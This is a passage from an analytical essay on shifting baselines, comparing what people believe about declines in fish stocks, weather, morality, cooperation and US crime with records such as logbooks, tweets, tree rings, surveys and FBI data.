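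Publication bias may also have raised the total. Fisheries researchers have often made age differences their main question, and Soga and Gaston suggest that studies that found none may have gone unpublished. This could partly explain why the result was more one-sided for resource depletion than for climate change, where older people had the higher baseline in 24 of 31 measures. The severe decline in many fish populations could also explain it, since older fishers would have had more loss to remember.

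All 73 studies surveyed people of different ages at a single point in time, so the results don't show whether a population's idea of normal is falling. Young people in 1970 may also have named fewer depleted species than their elders, then learned of more as they grew older. Researchers would have to repeat the same questions over several decades to find out.

Most of the studies also lacked the historical data needed to check for memory illusion. Soga and Gaston argue that the illusion is unlikely to have had much effect, because nearly all of the studies took place where the environment was deteriorating. Older people are therefore unlikely to have imagined the whole decline, but they could still have exaggerated it. The Queensland fishers show how this can happen, because memory can inflate past catches whether or not the fish are disappearing.

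The statistical test also can't show whether the young underrate the loss or the old overrate it. It rejects the hypothesis that older and younger people are equally likely to have the higher baseline, but older people would have the higher baseline in either case.

### How a catch record separates the explanations

Suppose an interviewer asks two fishers how much a boat landed on an average day in 1990 and how much it lands now. Both correctly say 40 kilograms for the present. The older fisher, who was working in 1990, says 100 kilograms for that year. The younger one, who started in 2015, assumes it was 50. The older fisher therefore believes that catches have fallen by 60 per cent, and the younger believes they have fallen by 20 per cent.

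The interviewer then finds the boats' logbooks from 1990. The table gives three possible results.

| Average catch in the 1990 logbooks | Real fall since 1990 | Who is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100 kg | 60 per cent | The younger fisher underrates the loss |
| 50 kg | 20 per cent | The older fisher overrates the loss |
| 80 kg | 50 per cent | The younger fisher underrates it and the older one overrates it |

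The older and younger fisher give the same pair of answers in all three rows, so without the logbooks a vote-counting review would class every row as a case of older people holding a higher baseline. Only the top row is a clear case of generational amnesia with an accurate older witness. In the middle row, the younger fisher is right, even if only by luck, and the older one has a memory illusion.

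The wording of the question also matters. If the interviewer had asked each fisher only about his own career, the younger one might have said that catches had fallen from 45 kilograms in 2015 to 40 now. Both that answer and the older fisher's 60 per cent could be accurate, because they cover different periods. Papworth and colleagues identified this problem in the Mexican study, and a logbook can't solve it if the interviewer never asked the younger fisher about 1990.

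Catch records are also limited because they measure what people caught, not how many fish there were. If a stock halves while better equipment makes each boat twice as effective, the daily catch stays the same. A fisher with a perfect memory would report no change in his catch, and the logbooks would show no change either. According to Daw, better technology and travel to new fishing grounds can hide a decline, while crowding among boats or a fisher's ageing can exaggerate one.

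Researchers can reduce this problem by counting fish underwater, as they did in Brazil, but different records do not always agree. *Perceptions of trends in Seychelles artisanal trap fisheries* compared fishers' memories with catch monitoring and divers' counts, and the three sources showed different trends. Faulty memory is one possible reason. The researchers also point to the assumptions scientists make when they analyse conventional data, so a fisher who disagrees with the official trend isn't necessarily wrong.

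## Abnormal weather that comes to seem normal

The studies of birds and fish tested whether baselines move, but not how fast. Weather is better for studying the speed, because detailed temperature records cover the whole United States and people there constantly comment on the weather. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, used such comments to estimate how many years of past weather people treat as normal.

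### How long unusual temperatures attract comment

The researchers collected 2.18 billion tweets that people in the continental United States posted between March 2014 and November 2016, and picked out those containing weather words. They compared each county's weekly temperatures with its averages for the same weeks in 1981–1990. Some places and seasons had warmed since then, while others had cooled or hardly changed. A week 3 °C below the old average could therefore be a surprise in one county but happen for the fifth year in a row in another, which let the researchers compare how much people tweeted about the weather in each case.

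People tweeted more about weather that was unusual for the place and time of year, but the effect soon faded when such weather recurred year after year. In the coldest quarter of the data, a week 3 °C below the 1980s average prompted no extra tweets about the weather once a county had had such cold for more than five years in a row. People based their expectations on the weather of two to eight years earlier, and most heavily on that of two to four years earlier. The effect faded even faster for hot, humid weeks, but that estimate is less precise. When the researchers included less humid places, the effect of heat became smaller and much less certain.

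Moore and colleagues tested whether people stop mentioning a temperature because it no longer bothers them. They scored the mood of tweets that contained no weather words. Unusually cold winter weeks and unusually hot, humid summer weeks made the mood more negative, even after five to ten years of exposure. People apparently still minded these temperatures after they had stopped remarking on them.

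Other analyses of tweets support parts of this account. *Social Sensing of Heatwaves*, which covered the United Kingdom, the United States and Australia, suggests that the number of tweets depends more on how unusual the heat is locally than on the temperature itself. *The 2023 report of the Lancet Countdown on health and climate change* used 8.2 billion tweets from 190 countries and found that the harm heatwaves did to people's expressed mood increased over an eight-year period, though this may be because the heatwaves themselves became worse. Neither analysis estimated how quickly expectations change, so neither tests the figure of two to eight years.

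Tweets also measure what people find worth mentioning, which may differ from what they know. Someone may stop posting about warm Februaries because all their friends have noticed them too, so the results are not direct evidence of personal amnesia. The researchers also tracked the weather history of places, not people, so they treated a user who had just moved from Alaska to Florida as having experienced 15 years of Florida weather.

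### The arithmetic of a moving baseline

A baseline of a few years can hide a large loss. Suppose a good starts at 100 points and falls by 1 point a year, and people compare each year with the mean of the previous five. After 50 years the good stands at 50. The previous five years were 55, 54, 53, 52 and 51, which average 53, so the loss looks like 3 points, just as it did 20 years earlier.

In general, if the good falls by *d* points a year and people compare it with the mean of the previous *n* years, the apparent loss is *d*(*n* + 1)/2. This doesn't depend on how long the decline has lasted, so people can tell how fast the good is falling but not how much of it has gone. If the yearly fall doubles, the apparent loss rises to 6 points. If the decline stops, the apparent loss shrinks to zero within five years, and people may feel things have recovered although they have regained none of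 the 50 points.

The table compares this steady decline with a sudden 20-point drop in a good that is stable before and after.

| What people compare the present with | Apparent loss after 50 years of steady decline | Apparent loss in the year of a sudden drop | Apparent loss five years after the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the previous 5 years | 3 | 20 | 0 |
| Mean of the previous 10 years | 5.5 | 20 | 10 |
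| Mean of the previous 30 years | 15.5 | 20 | 16.7 |
| The original level | 50 | 20 | 20 |

A longer baseline helps, but even a 30-year one hides more than two thirds of the steady loss. A sudden drop first appears at full size whatever the baseline, though people with a short one soon get used to it. If people notice only gaps of at least 10 points, those with a five-year baseline will notice the sudden loss of 20 points for three years but never notice the steady loss of 50.

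Moore and colleagues applied their estimated baseline to 40 simulations of American temperatures up to 2100, in a scenario with high greenhouse gas emissions. The warming becomes very large compared with the 1981–2010 average, but because the baseline moves, a typical year is only slightly warmer than people expect, and 26 per cent of years are cooler. This assumes that people will keep adjusting as quickly as they did in 2014–2016, even at temperatures that nobody in the data had experienced. It also leaves out storms, floods and wildfires, which the researchers say may be harder to get used to.

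A moving baseline can also cause false alarms. As winters warm, a winter that would have been ordinary in the 1980s begins to look harsh, and people in counties that had recently warmed tweeted more about cold weather. Climate Central (2019), an American climate organisation, reported that people in 159 of 239 locations had perceived more cold weeks in one winter than there were. However, this figure appears to come from applying the estimated baseline to temperature records. If so, it is a prediction of what residents perceived, and checking it would require asking them.

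### Temperature graphs and frozen lakes

If people notice sudden changes more easily than gradual ones, it may help to describe gradual warming through its yes-or-no effects, such as whether a lake froze. Liu, Snell and colleagues tested this in *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*. They had 799 Americans read online about a fictional town known for ice skating. About half saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and the others saw a graph of whether its lake had frozen each winter. The researchers made the graphs in pairs, with an equally strong trend in both.

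People who saw the lake graph rated the effect of climate change on the town at 7.5 on average, on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 6.6 for those who saw the temperatures. The lake group also thought the temperature had changed more, although only the other group had seen temperatures. The published version, *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), puts the difference in perceived impact at 0.40 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.26 to 0.54. At that size, the average person in the lake group would give a higher rating than about two thirds of the temperature group. The researchers found a similar difference, 7.8 against 6.7, when they used records from five real lakes chosen for their strong trends.

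Liu and colleagues think that yes-or-no data create an illusion of a sudden shift. In another experiment, they generated lake and temperature graphs from steady trends, with no point where the pattern changed markedly. Yet 73 per cent of people who saw a lake graph said it contained such a point, compared with 56 per cent of those who saw a temperature graph. People who thought they saw one also rated the impact of climate change higher.

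The illusion may have a statistical cause. Temperatures vary so much from year to year that a small rise in the average can look like ordinary variation. A lake record shows only whether the lake froze each winter, so a cluster of unfrozen winters stands out. A statistical model that calculated the most likely point of change produced much the same error as the participants did.

Emotion could also be part of the explanation, since people may care more about losing their skating than about a few degrees. The researchers tested this by relabelling the same yes-or-no data as winters above or below 29 °F. The labels made some difference when the trend was unclear but little when it was obvious.

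A higher rating isn't necessarily more accurate. The town was fictional, so neither 6.6 nor 7.5 can be checked against a correct answer, and some participants gave higher ratings after seeing a break that wasn't there. The graphs also showed all 80 years at once, so participants didn't have to rely on memory. Liu and colleagues ask whether people would be slower to get used to a lake that abruptly stopped freezing, but they did not test this. If people judge by the previous five years, an unfrozen lake will seem normal after five winters.

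### Four centuries of droughts and floods

Written records could in principle give people a longer baseline than their own recent experience. In *Archival and palaeoenvironmental documentation of extreme climate events reveals generational amnesia*, Song, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined how chroniclers in northern China described droughts and floods between 1470 and 1900. They compared official histories, local gazetteers and other documents with a reconstruction of wet and dry years based on tree rings, which don't depend on what anyone considered normal. They sorted the years in each record into five levels, from severely dry to severely wet, and found that the two records disagreed in 126 of the 208 years they could compare.

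If the chroniclers judged each year by recent experience, their accounts should match the tree rings better when researchers compare each tree-ring value with the preceding decades instead of the whole period. Over the four centuries, this raised the correlation only slightly, from 0.19 to about 0.20, a rise of at most 5.4 per cent. When the researchers analysed overlapping stretches of 200 years, the correlation rose by up to 20 per cent, and the preceding period that gave the best match averaged 33 years. Song and colleagues interpret this as generational amnesia, because the best-matching periods, of 20 to 40 years, are about as long as a generation.

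This is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. Anyone who tries many windows and picks the best will probably find some improvement by chance. The tree rings are also an imperfect record, and correlated at only 0.35 with measured rainfall in the twentieth century. The researchers usually classed a drought or flood as severe when the documents described serious harm to people. A drought that followed several wet decades may have done more harm because farmers had come to rely on the rain, in which case the chroniclers described its effects correctly.

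Song and colleagues also simulated chroniclers who judged the weather by either their own lifetimes or a shared archive. Only those who relied on their own lifetimes reproduced the pattern in the real documents. But the chroniclers' lifespans almost entirely determined the best window in the simulation, so it shows only that generational amnesia could have caused the pattern.

The Chinese window is several times longer than the American one, but the American study looked at whether Twitter users thought the week's weather was worth mentioning, while the Chinese study looked at whether chroniclers thought a drought belonged in the history of a province. Neither figure is a general limit on how far back people can remember.

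### Believing in warming without remarking on it

People can stop remarking on warm weather and still believe that the climate is changing, because they also learn about it from scientists and the news. In *Tracking Public Beliefs About Anthropogenic Climate Change*, Hamilton, Hartter and colleagues (2015) analysed more than 28,000 interviews from 35 American surveys between 2010 and 2015, a period that overlaps with that of the tweets. More than half of respondents accepted that human activity was changing the climate, and another 30 to 40 per cent thought it was changing mainly for natural reasons. Very few of these people can have based their belief only on the weather of the previous five years.

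The tweets don't show whether getting used to the weather affects what people think about climate change, as Popular Science's *Like a boiling frog, humans quickly normalize extreme temperatures* pointed out. In a preliminary test, Moore and colleagues found that belief in climate change varied between counties with how unusual recent temperatures were by the moving baseline, even after they adjusted for longer-term warming. Other evidence is mixed. According to *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions*, a review of 73 papers found that some linked experience of the weather to climate beliefs, but many did not, especially those with the best methods for identifying a cause.

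Believing that the world is warming is also different from noticing that one's own town has warmed. *Detecting local environmental change* (2019) found that people in Florida could not detect increases in local temperature over five years, though some detected changes in rainfall. Political ideology and beliefs about climate change predicted their sense of risk better than the local weather did. But a five-year trend is hard to notice, because one unusual winter can outweigh it. *Hot dry days increase perceived experience with global warming* (2021) compared answers from a larger survey, of 13,607 Americans, with local trends from 2008 to 2015. People were more likely to say they had experienced global warming where hot, dry days had become more common.

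People seem to do better over longer periods. *Do pastoral and agro-pastoral perceptions align with observed climate extremes?* compared the answers of 198 respondents in Pakistan's Koh-e-Suleiman Range with weather records from 1980 to 2022. About 83 per cent correctly said temperatures had risen, and 88 per cent that floods had become more frequent. Only 25 per cent were right about dry spells, and 60 per cent overestimated them. As in the Black Forest, pessimism may account for some of the correct answers, but it can't explain why 72 per cent correctly said cold spells had become rarer.

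People's answers also agree more when the local trend is clear. *On people's perceptions of climate change and its impacts in a hotspot* asked people at three altitudes about winter cold. At middle altitudes, where winters had clearly become milder, most people said so. In the lowlands, where the records showed no clear trend, people were almost equally divided between saying winters were less cold, colder or unchanged. Highland residents thought winters were getting colder. This partly contradicts the records, but some of the highland data were missing.

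The choice of period matters for temperatures as it does for catches. *Perceptions of environmental changes among a climate-vulnerable population from Bangladesh* asked residents about the previous 20 years. Temperatures in the region had risen by an average of 0.006 °C a year since 1951, but between 2001 and 2020 they fell by 0.036 °C a year, because the first of those two decades was exceptionally hot. A resident who said it had become warmer would have been describing the 70-year trend correctly, but not the trend over the previous 20 years.

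## The belief that people are less kind and honest than they were

Kindness and honesty leave no record like a temperature series or a fisher's logbook, so it is harder to show that people are wrong about a decline in either. Mastroianni and Gilbert therefore compared people's answers about moral change with repeated surveys about the present. If morality had declined, the answers about the present should have become less favourable over the years.

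The belief in moral decline is widespread and old. Mastroianni and Gilbert found 177 questions about moral change that pollsters had put to about 220,000 Americans between 1949 and 2019. On 84 per cent of these questions, a majority said morality had declined, and the share of people who said so did not change significantly over the 70 years. A majority also said so on 86 per cent of 58 questions put to about 354,000 people in 59 other countries between 1996 and 2007.

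When pollsters asked about particular groups, 59 per cent of Americans said that the treatment of African Americans had improved, and about half said the same of people with physical disabilities and of gay people. These answers suggest that respondents did not assume decline everywhere, although many still failed to report improvements that Mastroianni and Gilbert consider clear.

Because the polls don't show how large a decline people perceive, Mastroianni and Gilbert asked Americans to rate how "kind, honest, nice, and good" people were at different times, on a seven-point scale. In a sample of 698 people, the average rating was 4.91 for 2000, 4.76 for 2010 and 4.39 for 2020. Both liberals and conservatives saw a decline, though conservatives saw a steeper one. In another sample, participants thought that individuals had become worse as they aged and that new generations were worse than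 the ones they replaced.

People's ratings of current morality showed no such fall. Mastroianni and Gilbert found 107 questions on the subject that pollsters had put to about 4.5 million Americans between 1965 and 2020. They had asked each question at least twice, at least ten years apart. Pollsters asked, for example, whether most people try to be helpful and how often the respondent had carried a stranger's bags. On average, the year of the survey explained less than 0.3 per cent of the variation in answers. Surveys of 7.4 million people in other countries gave a similar result.

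### How a steady state can look like a decline

Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that two biases combine to create the illusion of moral decline. Biased exposure means people see more bad news than good about people in general. Biased memory means they forget bad events faster than good ones, or the feelings those bad events caused fade faster.

Suppose that the people of a town do 50 kind and 50 unkind things every year. A resident hears about more of the unkind ones through gossip and news, so she learns of 20 kind acts and 30 unkind ones, and 40 per cent of what she hears about is kind. Twenty years later she remembers half of those kind acts but only a quarter of the unkind ones, on average 10 and 7.5, so 57 per cent of what she remembers is kind. The town's behaviour hasn't changed and she still hears about the same mix of acts each year, but she concludes that kindness has fallen by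 17 percentage points.

In this example, biased exposure makes the present look bad, but the past would look equally bad if she forgot kind and unkind acts at the same rate. Biased memory creates the apparent decline, and could do so even without biased exposure. If she heard of 25 kind and 25 unkind acts, the present would look 50 per cent kind and the remembered past 67 per cent. She would also give a pollster the same answer about the present every year, which explains the flat ratings.

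The rates of forgetting are invented. Some of the evidence for biased memory, such as the holiday studies by Mitchell and colleagues, comes from people's recollections of their own lives. It doesn't show how quickly people forget a stranger's rudeness.

### People one knows, and years before one's birth

If this account is right, people should see less decline, no decline or even improvement in their friends and colleagues, about whom they hear mostly good things. Which of these they see depends on how they combine their memories. Suppose the resident sees 35 kind and 15 unkind acts by her friends each year and forgets them at the same rates as before. Her friends look 70 per cent kind now and 82 per cent kind in memory, so they seem to have got worse, though by less than the town as a whole.

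But suppose she judges by an overall feeling, in which each unkind act cancels a kind one. Her friends then score 20 now and about 14 in memory, so they seem to have improved. The town scores minus 10 now and plus 2.5 in memory, so it still seems to have declined. The account is therefore consistent with several results, which makes it harder to refute.

Mastroianni and Gilbert tested the prediction with 283 Americans, who compared people in 2005 with people in 2020. The participants thought people in general had worsened by 0.36 points, but that those they had known personally at both dates had improved by 0.23 points. They also rated the younger people who had entered their lives since 2005 as less good than the older people who had left, but this gap was smaller than the one they saw among people in general.

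The result depends on which participants are included. Mastroianni and Gilbert began with 500 and dropped 217, mostly for failing attention checks. When they included all 500, the perceived decline among people in general was no longer statistically significant. People could also think well of old acquaintances for other reasons, such as having lost touch with those who treated them badly.

A second test covered the years before participants were born. People have no memories of those years, so biased memory should not make them look better than later years. In a sample of 387 Americans, the average rating was 5.05 for 40 years before the participant's birth, 5.14 for 20 years before and 5.13 for the year of birth. It then fell to 4.96 for the year the participant turned 20 and 4.27 for 2021.

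Later studies support this result. Clearer Thinking's *Report #10* (2024), part of a project that repeats recent psychology studies, describes a replication with 533 people. Their ratings of how kind and honest people were fell by 0.31 points from the year they were born to the year they turned 20, and by another 0.73 points from then to the present. The ratings hardly differed among the three earliest dates. In *The belief in a decline in cooperation in the USA and China*, Liu, Spadaro and colleagues (2026) asked people how many others would cooperate in a game. Participants perceived a decline during their lifetimes but no significant change before they were born.

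The cause is less certain. Clearer Thinking notes that the replication provides no causal evidence for either bias, and generational amnesia would lead to the same ratings. If kindness had really been falling for a century, people who didn't know how kind others were before they were born would report a fall during their lives and none before. Participants with no idea what people were like in 1940 may also have repeated the rating they gave for their birth year.

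The replication also casts some doubt on Mastroianni and Gilbert's finding that young and old people see the same decline per year. Age made no significant difference to the total decline people reported, and a 25-year-old who sees as much decline since birth as a 65-year-old must see a faster decline per year.

### Could ratings stay flat during a real decline?

Shifting standards could also explain the flat ratings. Suppose that strangers return 80 of every 100 lost wallets in 1970 but only 60 in 2020, and that people rate honesty against what they have come to expect. They might rate others 5 out of 7 in both years, although honesty has fallen by a quarter. If a pollster then asks about change, respondents who remember 1970 will correctly say that people have become less honest. Ratings can therefore stay flat while a widespread belief in decline is correct.

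This objection requires people's standards to shift while their memories remain accurate. If respondents had also forgotten how honest people were in 1970, they would have personal amnesia and report no change. The objection therefore depends on only part of what shifting baseline syndrome describes. It is still plausible, since a person can call today's strangers honest by today's standards and remember that strangers used to be more honest.

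Mastroianni and Gilbert acknowledge that the meaning of a word can shift and hide a real change. Residents of Los Angeles could have called the traffic "heavy" in both 1942 and 2022, although there was far more of it in 2022. Mastroianni and Gilbert reply that most of their questions concern specific behaviour, such as whether the respondent has let a stranger go ahead of them in line in the past year. Answers to these questions did not change either, and the meanings of "stranger" and "line" can hardly have shifted enough to hide a decline.

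This answers the objection for only some questions. What counts as respectful treatment, for example, could still vary with people's expectations. Some questions about behaviour also record only whether something happened, not how often. Someone who used to let a stranger go first every week, and now does so once a year, would answer "yes" both times. People may also exaggerate their own good deeds, and surveys cannot check this.

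### Cooperation in experiments

Experimental games avoid the problem of changing standards because researchers count what people do. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In the version Liu and colleagues described to their participants, two cooperators receive 40 points each and two defectors receive 20 each, but a player who defects against a cooperator receives 60. Each player is therefore tempted to defect, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

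Yuan, Spadaro and colleagues (2022), in *Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States?*, combined studies of such games from 1956 to 2017 and found no decline in cooperation and a slight increase. The studies involved more than 63,000 Americans, according to VU Amsterdam's *People have become more cooperative in the last 60 years* (2022). The news site Silicon Canals gives the increase as 21 per cent, which is probably a relative figure. Liu and colleagues quote a yearly trend from the same analysis that amounts to about 8 percentage points over the whole period, for example from 45 to 53 per cent.

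People think the opposite has happened. Liu and colleagues asked 628 Americans and 449 Chinese adults what percentage of people would have cooperated in various years, and paid a bonus for guesses close to the rate in archived experiments. The table compares the average guesses of the Americans who judged the years from 1960 to 2020 with the rates in American experiments from around each date.

| Year | Average guess | Rate in experiments | Number of studies |
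|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 53% | 51% | 6 |
| 1980 | 49% | 57% | 6 |
| 2000 | 45% | 52% | 39 |
| 2020 | 40% | 53% | 15 |

Participants' estimates were nearly right for 1960 but almost 14 points too low for 2020. Because the error was mainly about the present, it suggests biased exposure more than an overly positive memory of the past. This reading is tentative because there were only six early studies and many participants were guessing about years before they were born. Most players in such experiments were also students, who may cooperate more or less than the public that participants had in mind.

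The table is stronger evidence against a decline than for an increase. The experimental rate rose by only about 3 points between 1960 and 2020, less than it fluctuated in between. But if Americans had become much less cooperative in these games, as participants believed, the rate should have dropped noticeably.

The Chinese results are harder to judge. Participants' average guess at the cooperation rate fell from 60 per cent for 1960 to 36 per cent for 2020. *The changes in cooperation among strangers in China* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combined 254 studies and found that cooperation rose between 1999 and 2019. Liu and colleagues put the rise at from roughly 44 to 53 per cent. But that analysis includes several kinds of game. In one-off prisoner's dilemmas like the one participants read about, the rate was 44 per cent around 2010 and 41 per cent around 2020. Almost no Chinese experiments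 exist from before 2000, so there is no good record for checking most of the decline participants perceived.

The order of the questions may have encouraged people to report a trend. A reviewer quoted in Communications Psychology's *Peer Review File* (2026) worried that participants who judged the years in chronological order would sense that the researchers expected a trend. Mastroianni and Gilbert's participants also rated several dates in turn. Question order can't be the whole explanation, since polls that ask a single question about change also find a widespread belief in decline. Participants also did not extend the decline into the future. Americans' average guess for 2030, which came from a separate group, was 40 per cent, the same as for 2020.

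A larger limitation is that cooperating for points in a laboratory differs from returning a wallet or telling the truth. The students who took part in 1956 also came from a narrower section of society than those in 2017, so some of the change may reflect who was playing. Participants believed that people had become less cooperative in such games, even when they were paid for accuracy. The experiments contradict that belief, but they provide much weaker evidence about kindness and honesty in daily life.

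### Short series and falling trust

The blogger Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?* that the flat ratings are less informative than they seem. Among the questions he considers more objective measures of morality, he found only one that went back to the 1960s and three more to the 1970s. Most covered roughly 2000 to 2015. People who miss the good old days rarely mean 2000, and a slow decline might be hard to detect in 15 years.

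The oldest question asked whether people were afraid to walk alone at night near their homes. Alexander points out that violent crime rose greatly but the answers barely changed, perhaps because many people moved to safer suburbs. Answers can therefore stay the same even when the conditions they are meant to measure change.

He also found a clear decline in one of the few long series. He read a chart as showing that the share of Americans who thought other people were trustworthy fell from about 45 to 30 per cent over 50 years. A second question about trust showed a smaller fall. He wondered how Mastroianni and Gilbert could have considered such a change negligible, and suspected that their statistics made it look small.

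The arithmetic supports his suspicion. If trust falls steadily from 45 to 30 per cent and pollsters interview the same number of people each year, the year of the survey explains only about 0.8 per cent of the variation in individual answers. This is because people interviewed in the same year differ from one another far more than the average differs between years. The chart Alexander used gives the same figure. Even the average of 0.3 per cent that Mastroianni and Gilbert report could reflect a change of about 9 points on a question that divides people evenly.

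A second analysis by Mastroianni and Gilbert has a similar problem. They treated a change as negligible if it was smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary. Their model used survey year as the predictor, so this limit appears to apply to the change in a single year. If so, trust could fall by almost 5 points every year and still count as stable.

Trust is an opinion about other people, so it could have fallen because the news became more negative, even if people were as trustworthy as before. Cooperation in American experiments did not fall over the same decades, which also suggests that opinion changed more than behaviour. But this defence weakens Mastroianni and Gilbert's main argument, because if people's ratings of one another can fall while behaviour stays the same, they could also stay the same while behaviour gets worse.

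### The standards people grew up with

Alexander also suggests that many people who perceive moral decline are right by their own standards. He imagines an American born in 1940 who learned that morality meant going to church, waiting until marriage to have sex, working hard and avoiding drugs. By 2020, according to his figures, church membership had fallen from 75 to 50 per cent and the share of people who had used marijuana had risen from 4 to 49 per cent. Someone who still holds the values of 1940 will see a decline, even though surveys show that people are as helpful as ever. Alexander found no questions about sex, religion, drugs or hard work among the measures he regards as more objective.

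Here each person's standards stay fixed while society's change, whereas in the example of the lost wallets people's standards fell along with behaviour. Fixed standards could also produce flat ratings. Suppose each generation rates other people 6 out of 7 when young, 5 in middle age and 4 in old age, as behaviour moves away from the values it grew up with. If the three age groups are always the same size, every survey will average 5, even though everyone who is no longer young will truthfully report a decline.

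Researchers could test this by checking whether people born in the same years give lower ratings as they age. The models Mastroianni and Gilbert describe for these surveys used only the survey year, so they can't distinguish this possibility from ratings that stayed the same in every generation.

Alexander's explanation works better for polls about "moral values" than for ratings of kindness. A churchgoer might think people are less good because fewer go to church, but would have less reason to call them less kind. In the prisoner's dilemma questions, participants estimated only how many people would cooperate, and they still thought the number had fallen. Alexander is more sympathetic to Mastroianni and Gilbert's argument when it concerns specific qualities such as honesty and kindness.

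The ratings of earlier periods also give his explanation little support. If moral standards change steadily, the decades before a person's birth should also look worse by that person's standards, so ratings should rise until about the year of birth and fall afterwards. Alexander noticed that people rated 40 years before their birth slightly lower than 20 years before it, and the replication found the same. But the difference was only about 0.09 points in each study, compared with a fall of about 0.7 points since participants were 20. People may know too little about the standards of earlier generations to see a difference.

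In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) found that people changed their view of the past after learning more about its values. They asked 240 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom how much people valued being kind, honest, nice and good today, 20 years ago and 100 years ago. About half then talked with a language model trained only on text from before 1930 and tried to predict its moral judgements, such as whether a married woman should take a paid job if her husband could support the household. The others did the same with a modern model.

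Among those who used the historical model, the average rating of people 100 years ago fell from 5.49 to 4.66, and the perceived decline disappeared. With the modern model, the rating fell only from 5.54 to 5.39. Neither group significantly changed its rating of people today. Yakura and colleagues also asked how well people lived up to their values. On that measure, the historical model reduced the perceived decline from 1.05 to 0.23 points but did not eliminate it.

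The sessions typically lasted 22 minutes, so many participants can't have held their beliefs about the distant past very firmly. But the experiment doesn't show that the new ratings were more accurate. Participants may have rated the people of the 1920s lower because the opinions in the model's answers offended them, just as Alexander's imagined American rates the present lower for abandoning the values of 1940. We can infer little about how kindly people treated strangers from their disapproval of working wives.

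## Crime in the United States, nationally and near home

The United States has two long records of crime, and both include large rises and falls. For decades, pollsters have also asked Americans whether crime has increased or how safe they feel now. Comparing the answers with the records can show whether a question's wording affects which error people make.

### Police figures and the victimisation survey

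The FBI counts offences that the police know about. Its violent crime total covers murder, rape, robbery and aggravated assault, and its property crime total covers burglary, larceny and motor vehicle theft. Recorded violent crime rose steeply after the early 1960s and peaked in the early 1990s. The FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026) puts the violent crime rate at 327.6 per 100,000 people in 2025, which is 31 per cent lower than in 2006. Property crime fell by 54 per cent over the same period. The murder rate rose to 6.6 in 2020 but had fallen to 4.1 by 2025, matching the lowest rate since the FBI's estimates began in 1936.

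The second record is the National Crime Victimization Survey, which the government has run since 1973. Interviewers ask people aged 12 or over about crimes they have experienced, including those they never reported. The survey also counts simple assault, which the FBI's violent crime total leaves out, but it can't cover murder. *Perception and Reality* (Lopez and Graham, 2026) reports that the survey's violent crime rate fell from 79.8 per 1,000 people in 1993 to 23.3 in 2024.

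The two records usually agree on direction but not on size. For most kinds of violent crime, people report fewer than seven in ten cases to the police, so police figures can rise just because more victims come forward. The survey avoids this problem but has sampling error. Both records also have breaks. The FBI adopted a broader definition of rape in 2013, and it does not treat 2021 as comparable with other years because too few police agencies sent usable data.

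The survey recently changed its questionnaire, and in 2024 interviewers used the old and new versions side by side. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (2025) gives results from the old version. The new version produced higher figures, with 28.7 violent victimisations per 1,000 people in 2024 and 25.7 in 2025, according to The Good Men Project's *Violent, Property Crime Victimization Rates Fell in 2025, Federal Data Shows* (2026). Anyone who compared the old version's figure for 2024 with the new version's figure for 2025 would see a 10 per cent rise in a year when violence fell by about 10 per cent. Researchers who join fishers' memories to later logbooks risk a similar mistake.

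### Is there more crime than a year ago?

Since 1989, Gallup has asked Americans whether there is more or less crime in the country than a year ago. In Gallup's *Exploring the Local Positivity Bias in Crime Perceptions*, Frank Newport reports that a majority answered "more" in all of the first 32 polls except those in 2000, 2001 and 2025. The share answering "more" fell again in October 2026, to 46 per cent, according to The Good Men Project's *Americans Increasingly See Crime Declining, but Fears of Scams Persist, Survey Finds* (2026).

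The FBI's yearly crime rates can be compared with 16 of these polls between 2007 and 2025. The combined rate of violent and property crime fell in all 16 years, but a majority said "more" in 15 of them. Most of these crimes are thefts, though, and people may be thinking of violence when they answer. The violent crime rate rose in 2015, 2016 and 2020 and fell in the other 13 years. A majority said "more" in all three years when it rose and in 12 of the 13 when it fell. If a majority answer counts as the public's verdict, the hit rate is 100 per cent and the false alarm rate is 92 per cent.

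The table shows the FBI's crime rates per 100,000 people alongside poll answers from Gallup (2024) and Gallup's *Crime in U.S. Seen as Less Serious for Second Straight Year* (2025). The last column gives the share of people who would be afraid to walk alone at night somewhere within a mile of home.

| Year | Violent crime rate | Property crime rate | "More" in the US | "More" in own area | Afraid to walk at night |
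|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 477 | 3,335 | 68% | 51% | 37% |
| 2010 | 405 | 2,932 | 66% | 49% | 37% |
| 2014 | 372 | 2,566 | 63% | 44% | 37% |
| 2016 | 397 | 2,444 | 70% | 45% | 35% |
| 2019 | 369 | 2,082 | 64% | 43% | 37% |
| 2020 | 389 | 1,929 | 78% | 38% | 29% |
| 2022 | 390 | 1,971 | 78% | 56% | not asked |
| 2023 | 382 | 1,940 | 77% | 55% | 40% |
| 2024 | 363 | 1,761 | 64% | 49% | 35% |
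| 2025 | 328 | 1,535 | 49% | 30% | 31% |

The comparison is slightly unfair to respondents. Gallup usually asks in October, before the FBI has published full-year figures, and the FBI compares calendar years. People may also count offences that the FBI's totals omit. In 2025, identity theft and financial scams were the only crimes on Gallup's list that worried a majority of Americans, and neither belongs to the FBI's violent or property categories. Someone thinking of scams could have had good reason to say there was more crime, even while burglaries and robberies fell.

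### Did the answers follow the crime rate?

Even if people usually say there is more crime than a year earlier, their answers are still informative if fewer say so when crime falls. As crime fell in the 1990s, the share saying "more" dropped from 87 per cent in 1993 to 41 per cent in 2001. But the question asks only about the past year, so the share should have been low from the start of the decline in crime. Its gradual fall suggests that people were partly judging how bad crime was, not only how it had changed over the past year.

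That pattern ended in the 2000s. The share was back at 62 per cent by October 2002, and Lopez and Graham calculate that it averaged 69 per cent from 2005 to 2024, although crime fell in nearly every year of that period. Between 2006 and 2019 property crime fell by 38 per cent, yet the share saying "more" fell by only four percentage points.

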